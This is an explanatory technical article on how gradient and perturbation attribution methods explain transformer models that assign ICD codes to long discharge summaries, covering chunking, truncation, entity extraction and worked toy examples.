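# Gradient and perturbation attribution for transformers that assign medical codes to long clinical records

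## Medical coding and the need to show evidence

Medical coding translates a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals, insurers and researchers use the codes for billing, statistics and epidemiology. Professional coders have long assigned them by hand, and neural networks can now propose them from the text. Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer classifier gives a probability for every code but no reason for it, so researchers add attribution methods, which score each word of the record by its influence on a given code. Gradient methods compute the scores from the network's derivatives. Perturbation methods remove or mask words and measure how the output changes. Software can then highlight the highest-scoring words on the coder's screen.

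### Codes, coders and auditors

Most hospitals use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In its tenth revision, ICD-10, the code for ordinary high blood pressure is I10. The United States has its own version for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, which has over 70,000 codes according to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A separate American system, ICD-10-PCS, covers hospital procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, revises ICD-10-PCS every year. According to its *ERRATA* for the October 2026 release, the agency added 103 codes and deleted 38, leaving 79,258.

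Medical codes help determine what hospitals are paid. For a Medicare stay, a program uses the diagnosis and procedure codes, along with the patient's age, sex and discharge status, to assign the stay to a payment group. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Anatomy of Evidence* that each country has its own detailed rules for which codes a coder may assign. The coder may have to read thousands of words to choose them. Software can suggest codes, but Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that a reviewer must still find the passage behind each suggestion, which is slow when the record is long and there are many codes.

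Auditors need the same passage. In March 2026 the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle allegations that it had submitted inaccurate diagnosis codes to Medicare, or failed to withdraw them, to increase its payments from the programme (Department of Justice, *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). Part of the case concerned a scheme in which Aetna's own coders reviewed patients' charts for further conditions to bill. The government alleged that the company did not delete the inaccurate codes (Bloomberg Government, *Aetna Agrees to $118 Million Settlement in Medicare Fraud Suit*, 2026).

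CMS audits the private plans that cover Medicare patients by sampling 35 to 200 members of a plan and asking for proof of their diagnoses. One valid record per diagnosis is enough, though finding it may mean going through several charts, according to *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from the American nursing home association AHCA/NCAL. The publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that CMS intends to audit about 550 plans a year, up from about 60, and to increase its certified coders from 40 to about 2,000. CMS may also project the share of unsupported diagnoses in a sample onto the whole contract, so a few unsupported codes can become expensive. AI tools will help the auditors, but certified human coders will make every final decision.

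### From a record to one probability per code

Most coding models take as input the discharge summary, the document that sums up a hospital stay. Real ones often run to thousands of words. The following invented one is short enough to follow through a model:

> 72-year-old woman with hypertension, here for fever and productive cough. Chest X-ray: right lower lobe pneumonia. Good response to five days of ceftriaxone. Continue lisinopril 10 mg daily. Discharge diagnoses: pneumonia, hypertension.

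Hypertension, the medical term for high blood pressure, appears twice, and lisinopril, a drug that lowers it, appears once. A coder would assign I10 to this stay, plus a code for the pneumonia.

A hospital stay usually needs several codes, so the task is multi-label classification. Given a record *x* and a fixed list of *L* codes, the model must predict a vector **y** of *L* zeros and ones, where *y<sub>j</sub>* = 1 means that code *j* applies. The model computes a separate probability for each code. These probabilities need not add up to one, since the codes for pneumonia and hypertension can both apply to the same stay. Developers choose a threshold using records held out from training, and the model proposes every code whose probability is above it.

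Text is turned into a probability in a few steps, and each attribution method works on one or another of them. First, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Fever" may be one token, while a rarer word such as "lisinopril" may become three or four. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers learned for that token.

The embeddings pass through a stack of attention-based layers. In an attention layer, each position in the text receives a weighted average of information from the other positions. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the model computes them anew for each text. Each position's list of numbers therefore comes to depend on its context. In "no history of hypertension", the position of "hypertension" can take in information from "no", so its list of numbers differs from the one it would have in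 the summary above.

From the output of the last layer, the model computes a logit for each code, a raw score that can be any number. The sigmoid function turns a logit *z* into a probability:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A logit of 2.4 for I10 on the invented summary would give about 0.92, and a logit of −3 would give about 0.05.

A gradient describes how sensitive an output is to its inputs. For code *j* and token *i*, it is the list of derivatives ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub>, one for each number in the token's embedding **x**<sub>*i*</sub>. Each derivative is the rate at which the code's logit *z<sub>j</sub>* changes as that number changes. Attribution keeps the model's weights fixed and computes gradients with respect to the embeddings, whereas training computes them with respect to the weights and uses them to reduce the model's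 errors.

### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

Nearly all research on these models uses two collections of records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers must obtain credentials and sign a data-use agreement before they may download either. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, give their sizes after the usual preparation:

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
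|---|---|---|
| Code system | ICD-9 | ICD-10-CM |
| Discharge summaries | 52,723 | 122,304 |
| Patients | 41,126 | 65,675 |
| Distinct codes | 8,929 | 16,155 |

Fewer than a quarter of the ICD-10-CM codes occur in MIMIC-IV, and many of those occur only a few times. Some studies drop codes with fewer than ten training examples, so two papers' scores on "all codes" may cover different lists. Even a model that does well on both collections has been tested only on records that reflect the habits of one hospital's doctors and coders.

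The datasets also don't mark which passages support the codes the hospital assigned to each stay, and this gap matters more for attribution. A model trained on them learns that I10 belongs to a summary without being shown that the word "hypertension" is the reason. Professional coders have since marked the supporting passages for 302 MIMIC-III stays in a collection called MDACE.

### Plausible highlights and faithful ones

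An attribution score measures how much one token influenced the model's output for one code, so the same token has a separate score for each code. "Cough" might score high for pneumonia and near zero for hypertension (I10). A highlight is the set of tokens that a reader sees because their scores pass a threshold or rank highest.

Researchers judge highlights by their plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing a highlight is to people, and studies usually measure it by its overlap with passages that human coders marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model used.

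Plausibility and faithfulness can differ, as the invented summary shows. Suppose that in the training records nearly every patient on lisinopril also had the code I10, and that the model depends on the drug's name. Deleting both mentions of "hypertension" lowers the probability of I10 only from 0.92 to 0.91, while deleting "lisinopril" lowers it to 0.20. Any coder would accept a highlight on the two mentions of "hypertension", so it would be plausible, but it would be unfaithful because those words hardly affected the output. A highlight on "lisinopril" would be faithful but implausible, because doctors also prescribe the drug for heart failure and its name alone does not establish the diagnosis.

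The difference is harmless for this patient because I10 is correct either way. But if the next patient takes lisinopril for heart failure and has normal blood pressure, the same model would wrongly propose I10. A faithful explanation would highlight the drug's name, letting the coder see the mistake and reject the code. Edin and colleagues point out that when a model errs or depends on irrelevant words, an explanation can look plausible only by ignoring how the model reached its output. A coder who wants to find the right passage quickly mostly needs plausible explanations, while someone deciding whether to trust the model on new patients needs faithful ones.

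CAML, a 2018 coding model with an older architecture than the transformer, gave each code its own attention weights over the text and presented the most heavily weighted passages as the explanation. Most later papers did the same with their own models. Some asked clinicians to rate the passages, and others printed a few examples. Edin and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and found that most papers never compared attention weights with another method. They name two groups that tried something else. One devised a method that worked only on its own single-layer network, and did not compare it with any other. The other trained a simple linear model to imitate a larger one and used the linear model's weights as the explanation, but this was no better than attention. None of the earlier studies had tested faithfulness, so coders had no evidence that the highlighted passages showed what the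 model had used.

### Automated coding in 2026

Hospitals can now buy systems that assign medical codes without a person at each step. In October 2026, AKASA launched one for hospital stays that takes under 90 seconds (Fred Pennic, 2026, *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI*). Two months earlier, Oracle Health added automatic coding of professional fees to its assistant for clinicians (Jasmine Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*).

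Insurers blame such tools for rising bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing* estimates that about $2.3 billion in added spending may be tied to AI-enabled coding. The evidence that AI contributed is indirect. The association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* found that hospitals were coding more admissions as complex without recording the extra care that complex cases normally involve, and that the shift coincided with vendors' announcements and hospitals' survey answers about adopting AI. The analysis did not identify which claims AI had coded. The American Hospital Association rejects the charge. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients and to the move of simpler care out of hospitals, and calls human validation of codes "essential". Judging whether a particular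 code was justified requires checking the record, because claims data alone cannot settle it.

Many newer research systems are large language models that write out the codes as text. Wang and colleagues compared these models with classifiers on the same records, using micro-F1, which balances the share of proposed codes that are correct against the share of correct codes that the model proposes, pooled over all codes. With prompting alone, the language models scored below 6 out of 100 on the full code lists. After training for the task, the best of them scored 56.6 on MIMIC-III and 58.7 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 59.7 and 59.6 for PLM-ICD, a transformer classifier from 2022. On the 50 most frequent codes, the trained language models were ahead on MIMIC-III, by 73.6 to 68.1, and level on MIMIC-IV.

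The classifier's lead thus comes from the long list of rarer codes. When every code counts equally, PLM-ICD's advantage on MIMIC-III grows to 28.3 against 20.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a classifier scores every code on the list, whereas a language model has to generate each code itself and may omit a rare one even when the record contains the evidence. The two language models in the comparison had only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones now in use. The generative approach is also improving. Cheng and colleagues gained between 1.3 and 8.0 points of micro-F1 by having their models write short identifiers that clinically related codes partly share, instead of the ICD codes themselves.

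Classifiers also suit attribution. Each code has a single logit, computed whether or not the model proposes the code, so a coder can get one score per token for how much it raised or lowered the logit for I10. A language model writes a code as several tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, and a code it never writes has no output to attribute. Wang and colleagues suggest using a classifier to draw up a long list of candidates from all the codes and a language model to check them against the record.

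## Fitting a long record into a transformer

Most transformer coding models build on BERT or its successor RoBERTa, text encoders that developers train on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt to a task. Both read at most 512 tokens at a time, and the median discharge summary in MIMIC-III is nearly five times as long. Developers can cut the record short, split it into chunks, use a form of attention that needs less computation, or extract the medical phrases first. The choice affects accuracy and determines which words an attribution method can score.

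### Why the limit is 512 tokens

An attention layer does not account for word order by itself, so BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) explains that the number of these vectors sets the maximum input length. BERT has 512 of them, so it has none for a token at position 513.

Developers could train more positions, but the computation required for attention rises steeply with input length. Every token attends to every token, including itself, so an input of *n* tokens has *n*² pairs. *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) gives the complexity as *O*(*n*²*d*), where *d* is the length of the vector representing each token. An input of 512 tokens has about 262,000 pairs in each layer, while one of 5,120 tokens has about 26 million, a hundred times as many.

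The number of words that fit into 512 tokens depends on how the tokeniser splits them. Huang and colleagues found that ClinicalBERT, which kept BERT's general vocabulary, uses 1.60 tokens per word on MIMIC-III, while RoBERTa-PM, whose vocabulary comes from biomedical text, uses 1.35. The limit is therefore about 320 words for ClinicalBERT and 380 for RoBERTa-PM.

Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Automated ICD Coding using Extreme Multi-label Long Text Transformer-based Models*, counted the tokens in MIMIC-III discharge summaries with BERT's tokeniser. The median was 2,405, the 95th percentile 5,110 and the maximum 17,662.

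### Cutting the record short

Truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens, usually the first ones, and discards the rest. Truncating to 512 tokens makes coding much worse. Huang and colleagues tested this with LAAT, a 2020 coding model built on a recurrent network, which has no fixed input limit. When they cut its maximum input from 4,000 words to 512, micro-F1 fell from 57.5 to 47.3. BERT scored 38.9 on the first 512 tokens. Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer tried both the first and the last 512 tokens in *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021), and both did much worse than methods that took in more text.

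Extra text beyond a few thousand tokens adds little accuracy. *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network* (Li and Yu, 2019) raised the maximum input length of a convolutional network from 2,500 tokens to 6,500 in steps of 1,000. Micro-F1 stayed between 55.7 and 56.6, with no significant differences. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (Edin, Junge and colleagues, 2023), which reproduced and compared the leading models, also found that document length had little effect on accuracy.

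One likely reason is that discharge summaries repeat information. The invented summary mentions hypertension near the beginning and again near the end, so a model given only the first mention can still correctly predict I10.

The missing text matters more for explanations because words beyond the cut-off have no attribution score. Software cannot highlight these words, even when they contain the clearest statement of a diagnosis. On a coder's screen, they look the same as words that the model read and scored low, unless the software marks where the input ended.

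Recent models still truncate long records. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model that processes at most 2,500 tokens of a discharge summary. Wang and colleagues also shorten notes for the language models they trained to generate codes. Their software cuts text from the middle of long notes and prioritizes keeping the section headings and the block of discharge diagnoses.

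### How PLM-ICD reads a record in chunks

PLM-ICD, the classifier that led on the full code lists in the previous section, gets past the 512-token limit by splitting the record. It reads up to 3,072 tokens and truncates anything longer. Huang and colleagues chose this total because of memory limits; they trained the model on a single consumer graphics card. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which proposes a coding system of several language-model agents, still calls PLM-ICD the state of the art.

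The program first cuts the tokens *t*<sub>0</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>, … into consecutive chunks of *c* = 128:

*s<sub>k</sub>* = { *t<sub>i</sub>* : *ck* ≤ *i* < *c*(*k* + 1) }

A record of full length gives 24 chunks. The encoder, RoBERTa-PM, reads each chunk separately, as if it were a complete document, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The program then joins the outputs in their original order:

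**H** = concat(PLM(*s*<sub>0</sub>), …, PLM(*s*<sub>23</sub>))

**H** contains a vector **h**<sub>*i*</sub> for each of the 3,072 tokens. Splitting the text also saves computation, because each layer handles about 393,000 pairs of tokens (24 × 128²) instead of the 9.4 million needed for attention over the undivided text.

The next step, label attention, builds a separate summary of the record for each code. PLM-ICD takes this part from LAAT. For code *j*, the model gives every token a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the token vectors in those proportions:

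*e<sub>ji</sub>* = **w**<sub>*j*</sub> · tanh(**V** **h**<sub>*i*</sub>)

*a<sub>ji</sub>* = exp(*e<sub>ji</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*e<sub>jm</sub>*)

**d**<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>ji</sub>* **h**<sub>*i*</sub>

All codes share the matrix **V**, but each code has its own learned vector **w**<sub>*j*</sub>. For the 8,922 codes of MIMIC-III and a record of 3,072 tokens, the model computes about 27 million weights.

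Finally, the model compares the summary **d**<sub>*j*</sub> with another learned vector for the code, **u**<sub>*j*</sub>, to get the logit and the probability:

*z<sub>j</sub>* = **u**<sub>*j*</sub> · **d**<sub>*j*</sub>,  *p<sub>j</sub>* = σ(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose a record has three tokens, whose relevance scores for I10 are 4 for "hypertension", 3 for "lisinopril" and 0 for "pneumonia". The weights are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the product **u**<sub>*j*</sub> · **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is 3 for "hypertension", 1 for "lisinopril" and −2 for "pneumonia", the logit is the weighted sum of these products, about 2.4, which gives a probability of 0.92. "Pneumonia" has a positive weight although it lowers the logit, because a weight sets only how much of a token's vector enters the sum.

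Huang and colleagues removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. The full model scored 59.8 micro-F1 on the MIMIC-III test set:

| Change to PLM-ICD | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.8 |
| Predict codes from each chunk separately, keep the highest probability | 54.6 |
| Use a RoBERTa trained on general text | 54.2 |
| Replace label attention with one summary vector per chunk, averaged | 48.0 |

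Label attention made the largest difference. Without it, the model has to predict almost nine thousand codes from the same few hundred numbers. Predicting from each chunk separately can also miss codes that depend on facts in different places. For example, ICD-10 has a code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and a record may mention the two conditions a thousand tokens apart. In PLM-ICD, both mentions can contribute to the same weighted sum. *BERT for Long Documents* (2022) describes a similar design with chunks of 512 tokens and a separate set of weights for each code over the whole text.

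PLM-ICD originally scored 10.4 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over all codes and weights each code equally. Later papers report more than 20 for the same architecture. Much of the gap comes from how the score was calculated. Edin, Junge and colleagues found that earlier work had computed macro-F1 poorly, and their correction doubled it.

### PLM-CA

PLM-ICD occasionally crashed during training because numbers in its label attention grew too large for the computer to represent. Edin and colleagues replaced that part with the standard cross-attention of transformers and called the result PLM-CA. The encoder and the chunks stay the same. With **H** now written as one row per token, the new final layers compute:

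**K** = **H** **W**<sub>key</sub>,  **U** = **H** **W**<sub>value</sub>

**A**<sub>*j*</sub> = softmax(**C**<sub>*j*</sub> **K**<sup>T</sup>)

*p<sub>j</sub>* = σ(layernorm(**A**<sub>*j*</sub> **U**) **W**<sub>out</sub>)

Each token's vector yields a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which the model adds up. **C**<sub>*j*</sub> is a learned vector for code *j*, and **A**<sub>*j*</sub> contains that code's weights over all tokens. Layernorm rescales the weighted sum to a standard size.

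On MIMIC-III, PLM-CA scored 60.0 micro-F1 against 59.5 for PLM-ICD, and 24.7 macro-F1 against 23.3. These gains are small, and the main benefit is stable training. The change also affects how to interpret the attention weights. PLM-ICD learns a second vector for each code, **u**<sub>*j*</sub>, while PLM-CA uses the same **W**<sub>out</sub> for all codes. In PLM-CA, two codes can therefore get different probabilities from the same record only if their attention weights differ. Because of layernorm, the logit is also no longer a simple sum of one contribution per token, as it was in the toy example.

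### What chunk boundaries do to context

The encoder computes each token's vector using only the tokens in the same chunk. Suppose a chunk boundary falls just before the last word of "no history of hypertension". The encoder then computes the vector for "hypertension" without using "no". Label attention cannot correct this, because it adds vectors together without letting one token change another's. The model may assign I10, and a highlight on "hypertension" would correctly show where the error came from but would not show that the model had missed the negation.

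Chunk boundaries rarely split short phrases. A five-token phrase has a 3% chance of crossing a boundary when chunks are 128 tokens long, and less than 1% when they are 512. Boundaries more often separate related text that is further apart. In a long list under "Past medical history", for example, the heading may be several chunks before the last entry, so the vector for that entry carries no information about the heading.

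Chunk boundaries also help with attribution. Edin and colleagues point out that the vector at one position may represent other tokens, or several at once, because the encoder mixes information between positions. A high attention weight on a comma may therefore reflect a diagnosis elsewhere in the text. With separate chunks, that diagnosis must be in the same chunk as the comma, at most 127 tokens away in PLM-ICD. Gradients passing back through the encoder to the input also stay within the chunk.

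Huang and colleagues tested chunks of 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens while keeping the total at 3,072. Micro-F1 on the validation records was 57.8, 59.3, 59.6 and 59.2, respectively. Very short chunks clearly lowered the score, but 128 tokens seemed to be enough. Liu and colleagues later got better results with 512-token chunks. They suggest overlapping neighbouring chunks, so that a word at the edge of one chunk has its context in the next, but they did not test this.

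### Sparse attention

Longformer and BigBird avoid most chunk boundaries by changing the attention mechanism. In Longformer, most tokens attend only to a window of neighbours, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole text and pass information between distant parts. BigBird also connects some randomly chosen pairs of tokens. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and both models accept up to 4,096 tokens.

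Liu and colleagues compared this approach with chunking on MIMIC-III, using PLM-ICD's label attention throughout. For sparse attention they used a BigBird that they had trained further on the hospital's clinical notes. The chunked models below all use RoBERTa-PM:

| Total tokens | How the encoder reads them | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 24 chunks of 128 | 58.8 | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 32 chunks of 128 | 59.8 | 10.8 |
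| 5,120 | 40 chunks of 128 | 60.0 | 10.3 |
| 6,144 | 48 chunks of 128 | 59.5 | 11.4 |
| 4,096 | 8 chunks of 512 | 60.4 | 10.8 |
| 5,120 | 10 chunks of 512 | 60.7 | 11.1 |
| 4,096 | undivided, BigBird | 59.2 | 9.0 |

A model that read each record as eight chunks of 512 tokens scored 1.2 micro-F1 points higher than BigBird at the same total length, and it trained much faster. Huang and colleagues found a larger gap, with Longformer scoring 51.6 and PLM-ICD 59.8. Neither comparison isolates the attention mechanism, because the encoders were also pretrained differently. In Liu and colleagues' table, only the 60.7 is an average over several seeds. Still, neither comparison suggests that losing context at chunk boundaries reduces accuracy more than sparse attention does.

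BigBird's limit of 4,096 tokens also brings back truncation. More than 5% of MIMIC-III discharge summaries are longer, and Liu and colleagues note that the discharge diagnoses, the most important part for coding, come at the end. Chunking avoids this limit by splitting longer records into more chunks. With sparse attention, information can also spread across the whole input over successive layers, so a high attention weight on a token no longer means that the evidence lies within a known distance of it.

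### Extracting the medical entities first

Much of a discharge summary is irrelevant to its codes, so a program can pick out the medical entities, such as diseases, procedures and drugs, and pass only those to the classifier. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (DeYoung, Shing and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach, but its model reads a small window of text around each entity.

In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) discard the text surrounding clinical entities. One of them, who holds a medical degree, marked 85,328 entities in 400 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and the group trained two models on these annotations. The extraction model finds entities and classifies them as disorders, abnormal findings, normal findings, procedures, medications or "health context", which includes allergies and social circumstances. The second model labels each entity as present, absent, possible,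 hypothetical or about someone other than the patient.

The program then drops normal findings and anything absent or hypothetical. It keeps possible diagnoses, which American rules allow hospitals to code for inpatients, and family history. The remaining entities stay in order under their section headings, each with a marker for its category. The invented summary would shrink to something like this:

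> hypertension (disorder); fever, productive cough (abnormal findings); chest X-ray (procedure); right lower lobe pneumonia (disorder); ceftriaxone, lisinopril (medications). Discharge diagnoses: pneumonia, hypertension (disorders).

Across MIMIC-IV, the median summary fell from 1,627 words to 353, a reduction of about 78%. At RoBERTa-PM's 1.35 tokens per word, 353 words come to about 480 tokens, close to what the encoder can read in one piece. Douglas and colleagues trained PLM-CA once on the full summaries and once on the shortened ones:

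| | Full text | Entities only |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Training time (hours) | 28.8 | 10.9 |

The losses are statistically significant but small, though they are larger for rare codes. An earlier attempt by other researchers, which looked entities up in a dictionary, lowered micro-F1 by 9 points. The order of the entities still matters, since shuffling them and their headings lowered the new model's micro-F1 by a further 1.5 points and its macro-F1 by 3.0. Keeping only two categories, disorders and procedures, reduced the median input to 112 words but lowered micro-F1 by 6.7 points.

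Shortening the record to its entities also changes which words are highlighted for the coder. If any token in an entity scores highly for a code, the software highlights the whole entity. Douglas and colleagues compared the highlights with the passages coders had marked in MDACE, counting only codes that the model predicted correctly. With both full text and entities, about 65% of highlights matched the marked passage exactly. Highlights that contained only part of the passage fell from 19.5% with full text to 6.9% with entities, while those that contained the passage plus extra words rose from 9.7% to 20.4%.

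The extra words are often useful. For a code that specifies the left shoulder, the coders had marked "frozen shoulder" and the software highlighted "left frozen shoulder". The added word makes the highlight easier to read, but it is not evidence that the model used "left". Douglas and colleagues say that their method does not directly address faithfulness.

The classifier's attribution scores also cannot explain what the filter removes. In tests, the extraction model found 84.6% of disorders and 71.3% of health-context entities with exactly the right boundaries. If it misses a diagnosis entirely, or the second model wrongly marks one as absent, the classifier never receives the words. A coder who wants to know why the system failed to propose a code would also have to inspect the filter's output.

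### Where the evidence lies

How much truncation harms explanations depends on where the evidence is in the record. Beckh and colleagues plotted where two teams of professional coders had marked evidence in MDACE. The inpatient team, which coded for the hospital's bill, marked enough evidence to justify each code. The other team, which coded for professional fees (the charges for the clinicians' own work), tried to mark all the evidence.

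In discharge summaries, the inpatient team's evidence lay mostly near the beginning and the end. Beckh and colleagues had expected it to cluster at the beginning, because they assumed that coders read from the top and mark the first adequate passage. The professional-fee team's evidence showed no such pattern in discharge summaries. In physicians' notes, evidence tended to come towards the end.

For inpatient coding, cutting the middle of a long summary should therefore lose less evidence than cutting the end, which supports Wang and colleagues' choice for their language models. Cutting any part could still remove evidence that matters to a reviewer who wants every supporting passage.

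A patient's full chart is much harder to fit than the discharge summary alone because it also includes physicians' notes, radiology reports and other documents. The inpatient charts in *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) average 19,372 tokens. A model with a 6,000-token limit would process only 31% of a chart that long, whereas more than 95% of MIMIC-III discharge summaries fit within the same limit.

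Which 31% the model reads depends on how the software joins the documents. Doctors write the discharge summary at the end of the stay, so if the documents are in chronological order, the summary falls beyond the limit. That would be a serious omission, because 87.3% of the inpatient team's evidence is in discharge summaries. Putting the summary first would avoid the problem for most inpatient codes.

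It would help much less with coding for professional fees, because only 28.5% of that team's evidence is in discharge summaries, while 37.4% is in physicians' notes and 22.8% in radiology reports. When Cheng and colleagues also tested a model on these other notes, they raised its limit from 3,500 tokens to 5,000, but they estimate that truncation may still have discarded more than half of the text and the evidence.

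## Scores computed from gradients

Gradients can be used to score the tokens that reach the model with little computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the gradients of one code's logit for all tokens in a single backward pass. Four common methods build on this computation. Plain saliency uses the size of the gradients, and InputXGrad multiplies the gradients by the embeddings. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over many partly erased versions of the record, and DeepLIFT replaces them with differences from a reference text.

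### Saliency and InputXGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. Near a given image, the network behaves almost like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A small change to a pixel would alter the score most where the derivative is largest.

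A token's number in the vocabulary is only an index, so changing it slightly has no meaning. Text methods therefore take derivatives with respect to the embedding, as the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for healthcare models, also advises. The saliency of token *i* for code *j* is the length of its gradient vector:

*S<sub>ji</sub>* = ‖ ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub> ‖

Saliency measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. In the linear model *z* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is always larger for *x*<sub>1</sub>. But if *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 50, the whole output of 5 comes from *x*<sub>2</sub>.

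InputXGrad corrects this by multiplying each number in the embedding by its derivative:

**g**<sub>*ji*</sub> = **x**<sub>*i*</sub> ⊙ ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub>

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, so **g**<sub>*ji*</sub> has the same length as the embedding, and summing its entries gives one signed score. These scores are exact contributions in a linear model but only estimates in a neural network. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that InputXGrad implicitly compares the input with all zeros and assumes that the slope is constant between the two.

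That assumption fails where the slope changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10, then rises at the same rate as the input. At an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but InputXGrad gives the input a score of 10.1. Just below 10, the score is 0. The opposite problem, a flattened slope, matters more for discharge summaries because they repeat diagnoses.

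### A toy model with two mentions

Let *a* and *b* stand for two mentions of hypertension and *d* for a drug such as lisinopril. Each is 1 if the record contains it and 0 if not. Suppose the logit for I10 is:

*z* = −3 + 6(1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) + *d*

The middle term is 6 if at least one mention is present and 0 otherwise. With everything present, *z* = 4 and the probability is 0.98. Deleting one mention does not change either value. Deleting both mentions lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Deleting only the drug lowers the probability to 0.95.

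The derivatives are:

∂*z*/∂*a* = 6(1 − *b*),  ∂*z*/∂*b* = 6(1 − *a*),  ∂*z*/∂*d* = 1

At *a* = *b* = *d* = 1, the gradients are 0, 0 and 1. The first two are 0 because either mention alone suffices, so a small change to one of them has no effect. All the inputs are 1, so InputXGrad gives the same scores. A highlight based on these scores would show only the drug, although the two mentions together raise the logit six times as much as the drug does.

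### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this problem by using more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input **b**, an uninformative text that represents the absence of evidence. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real record **x** and averages the gradient along the way:

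**IG**<sub>*ji*</sub> = (**x**<sub>*i*</sub> − **b**<sub>*i*</sub>) ⊙ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub> (**b** + α(**x** − **b**)) dα

In the toy model with an all-zero baseline, every input equals α on the way from 0 to 1. The derivative for each mention is then 6(1 − α). It starts at 6, falls steadily to 0 and averages 3. The drug's derivative is always 1:

| | First mention | Second mention | Drug | Sum |
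|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The scores sum to 7, which equals the change in the logit from −3 at the baseline to 4 on the full record. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise.

Software approximates the integral with *m* evenly spaced steps. If the steps fall at α = 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1, each mention scores 3 − 3/*m*. One step gives 0, the same as InputXGrad. Ten steps give 2.7. Twenty give 2.85, which brings the total to 6.7, about 4% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if the two differ.

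In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend integrated gradients mainly with axioms, because they could find no experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. The sensitivity axiom says that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. InputXGrad violates this axiom wherever the gradient has fallen to zero. The implementation invariance axiom requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

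The axioms leave some choices open. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths also satisfy completeness, although they may treat interchangeable inputs differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they propose other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. For text, another problem is that a point halfway between the embeddings for "hypertension" and a mask token is not the embedding of any word, so the average includes the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

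### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, gets past flat slopes without taking many steps. The software runs the model on the record and on a reference input, which plays the same role as a baseline, and notes how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output. For a unit with a single input, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two differences:

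*m* = Δoutput / Δinput

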